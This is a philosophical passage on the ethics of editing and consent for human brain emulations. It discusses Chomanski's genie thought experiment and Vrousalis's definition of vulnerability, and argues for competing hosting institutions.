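Removing a trait from a copy does not always wrong it. If a copy asks to lose a phobia, granting the request looks like good medicine, and people already take drugs to change their moods. Removing homesickness so that a copy will work longer is harder to justify, because the change benefits the employer and the copy may not have agreed to it. The person scanned might have consented beforehand, but the copy has to live with the result. Asking the copy afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, since an edit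 that makes it content would also make it say that it is content.

The best test available is whether the copy itself consents before the edit, but this is imperfect because a copy that needs its owner's permission to keep running would find it hard to refuse. The engineers who cut functions out of the emulated chemist would also be doing experimental brain surgery on a person, and restoring the saved state would not undo any suffering in the versions they discarded.

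Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, examines this kind of power with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but the child will carry an implant that lets a man called Balthasar change its personality and intelligence, or kill it, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible to accept the offer if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if people there are selfish and cruel. Whether it is acceptable to create a being this vulnerable therefore depends on what others can be expected to do to it, which in the real world depends largely on institutions.

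Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation needs a computer to run on and a guarantee that nobody will edit it without permission. If only one company can provide these, the emulation is extremely vulnerable to that company. Chomanski therefore prefers many competing institutions to a central authority, since a mistreated copy might then be able to move to another host. But this would protect a copy only if it could pay for the move, and at $40,000 an hour, with AI doing most of the paid work, very few copies could.
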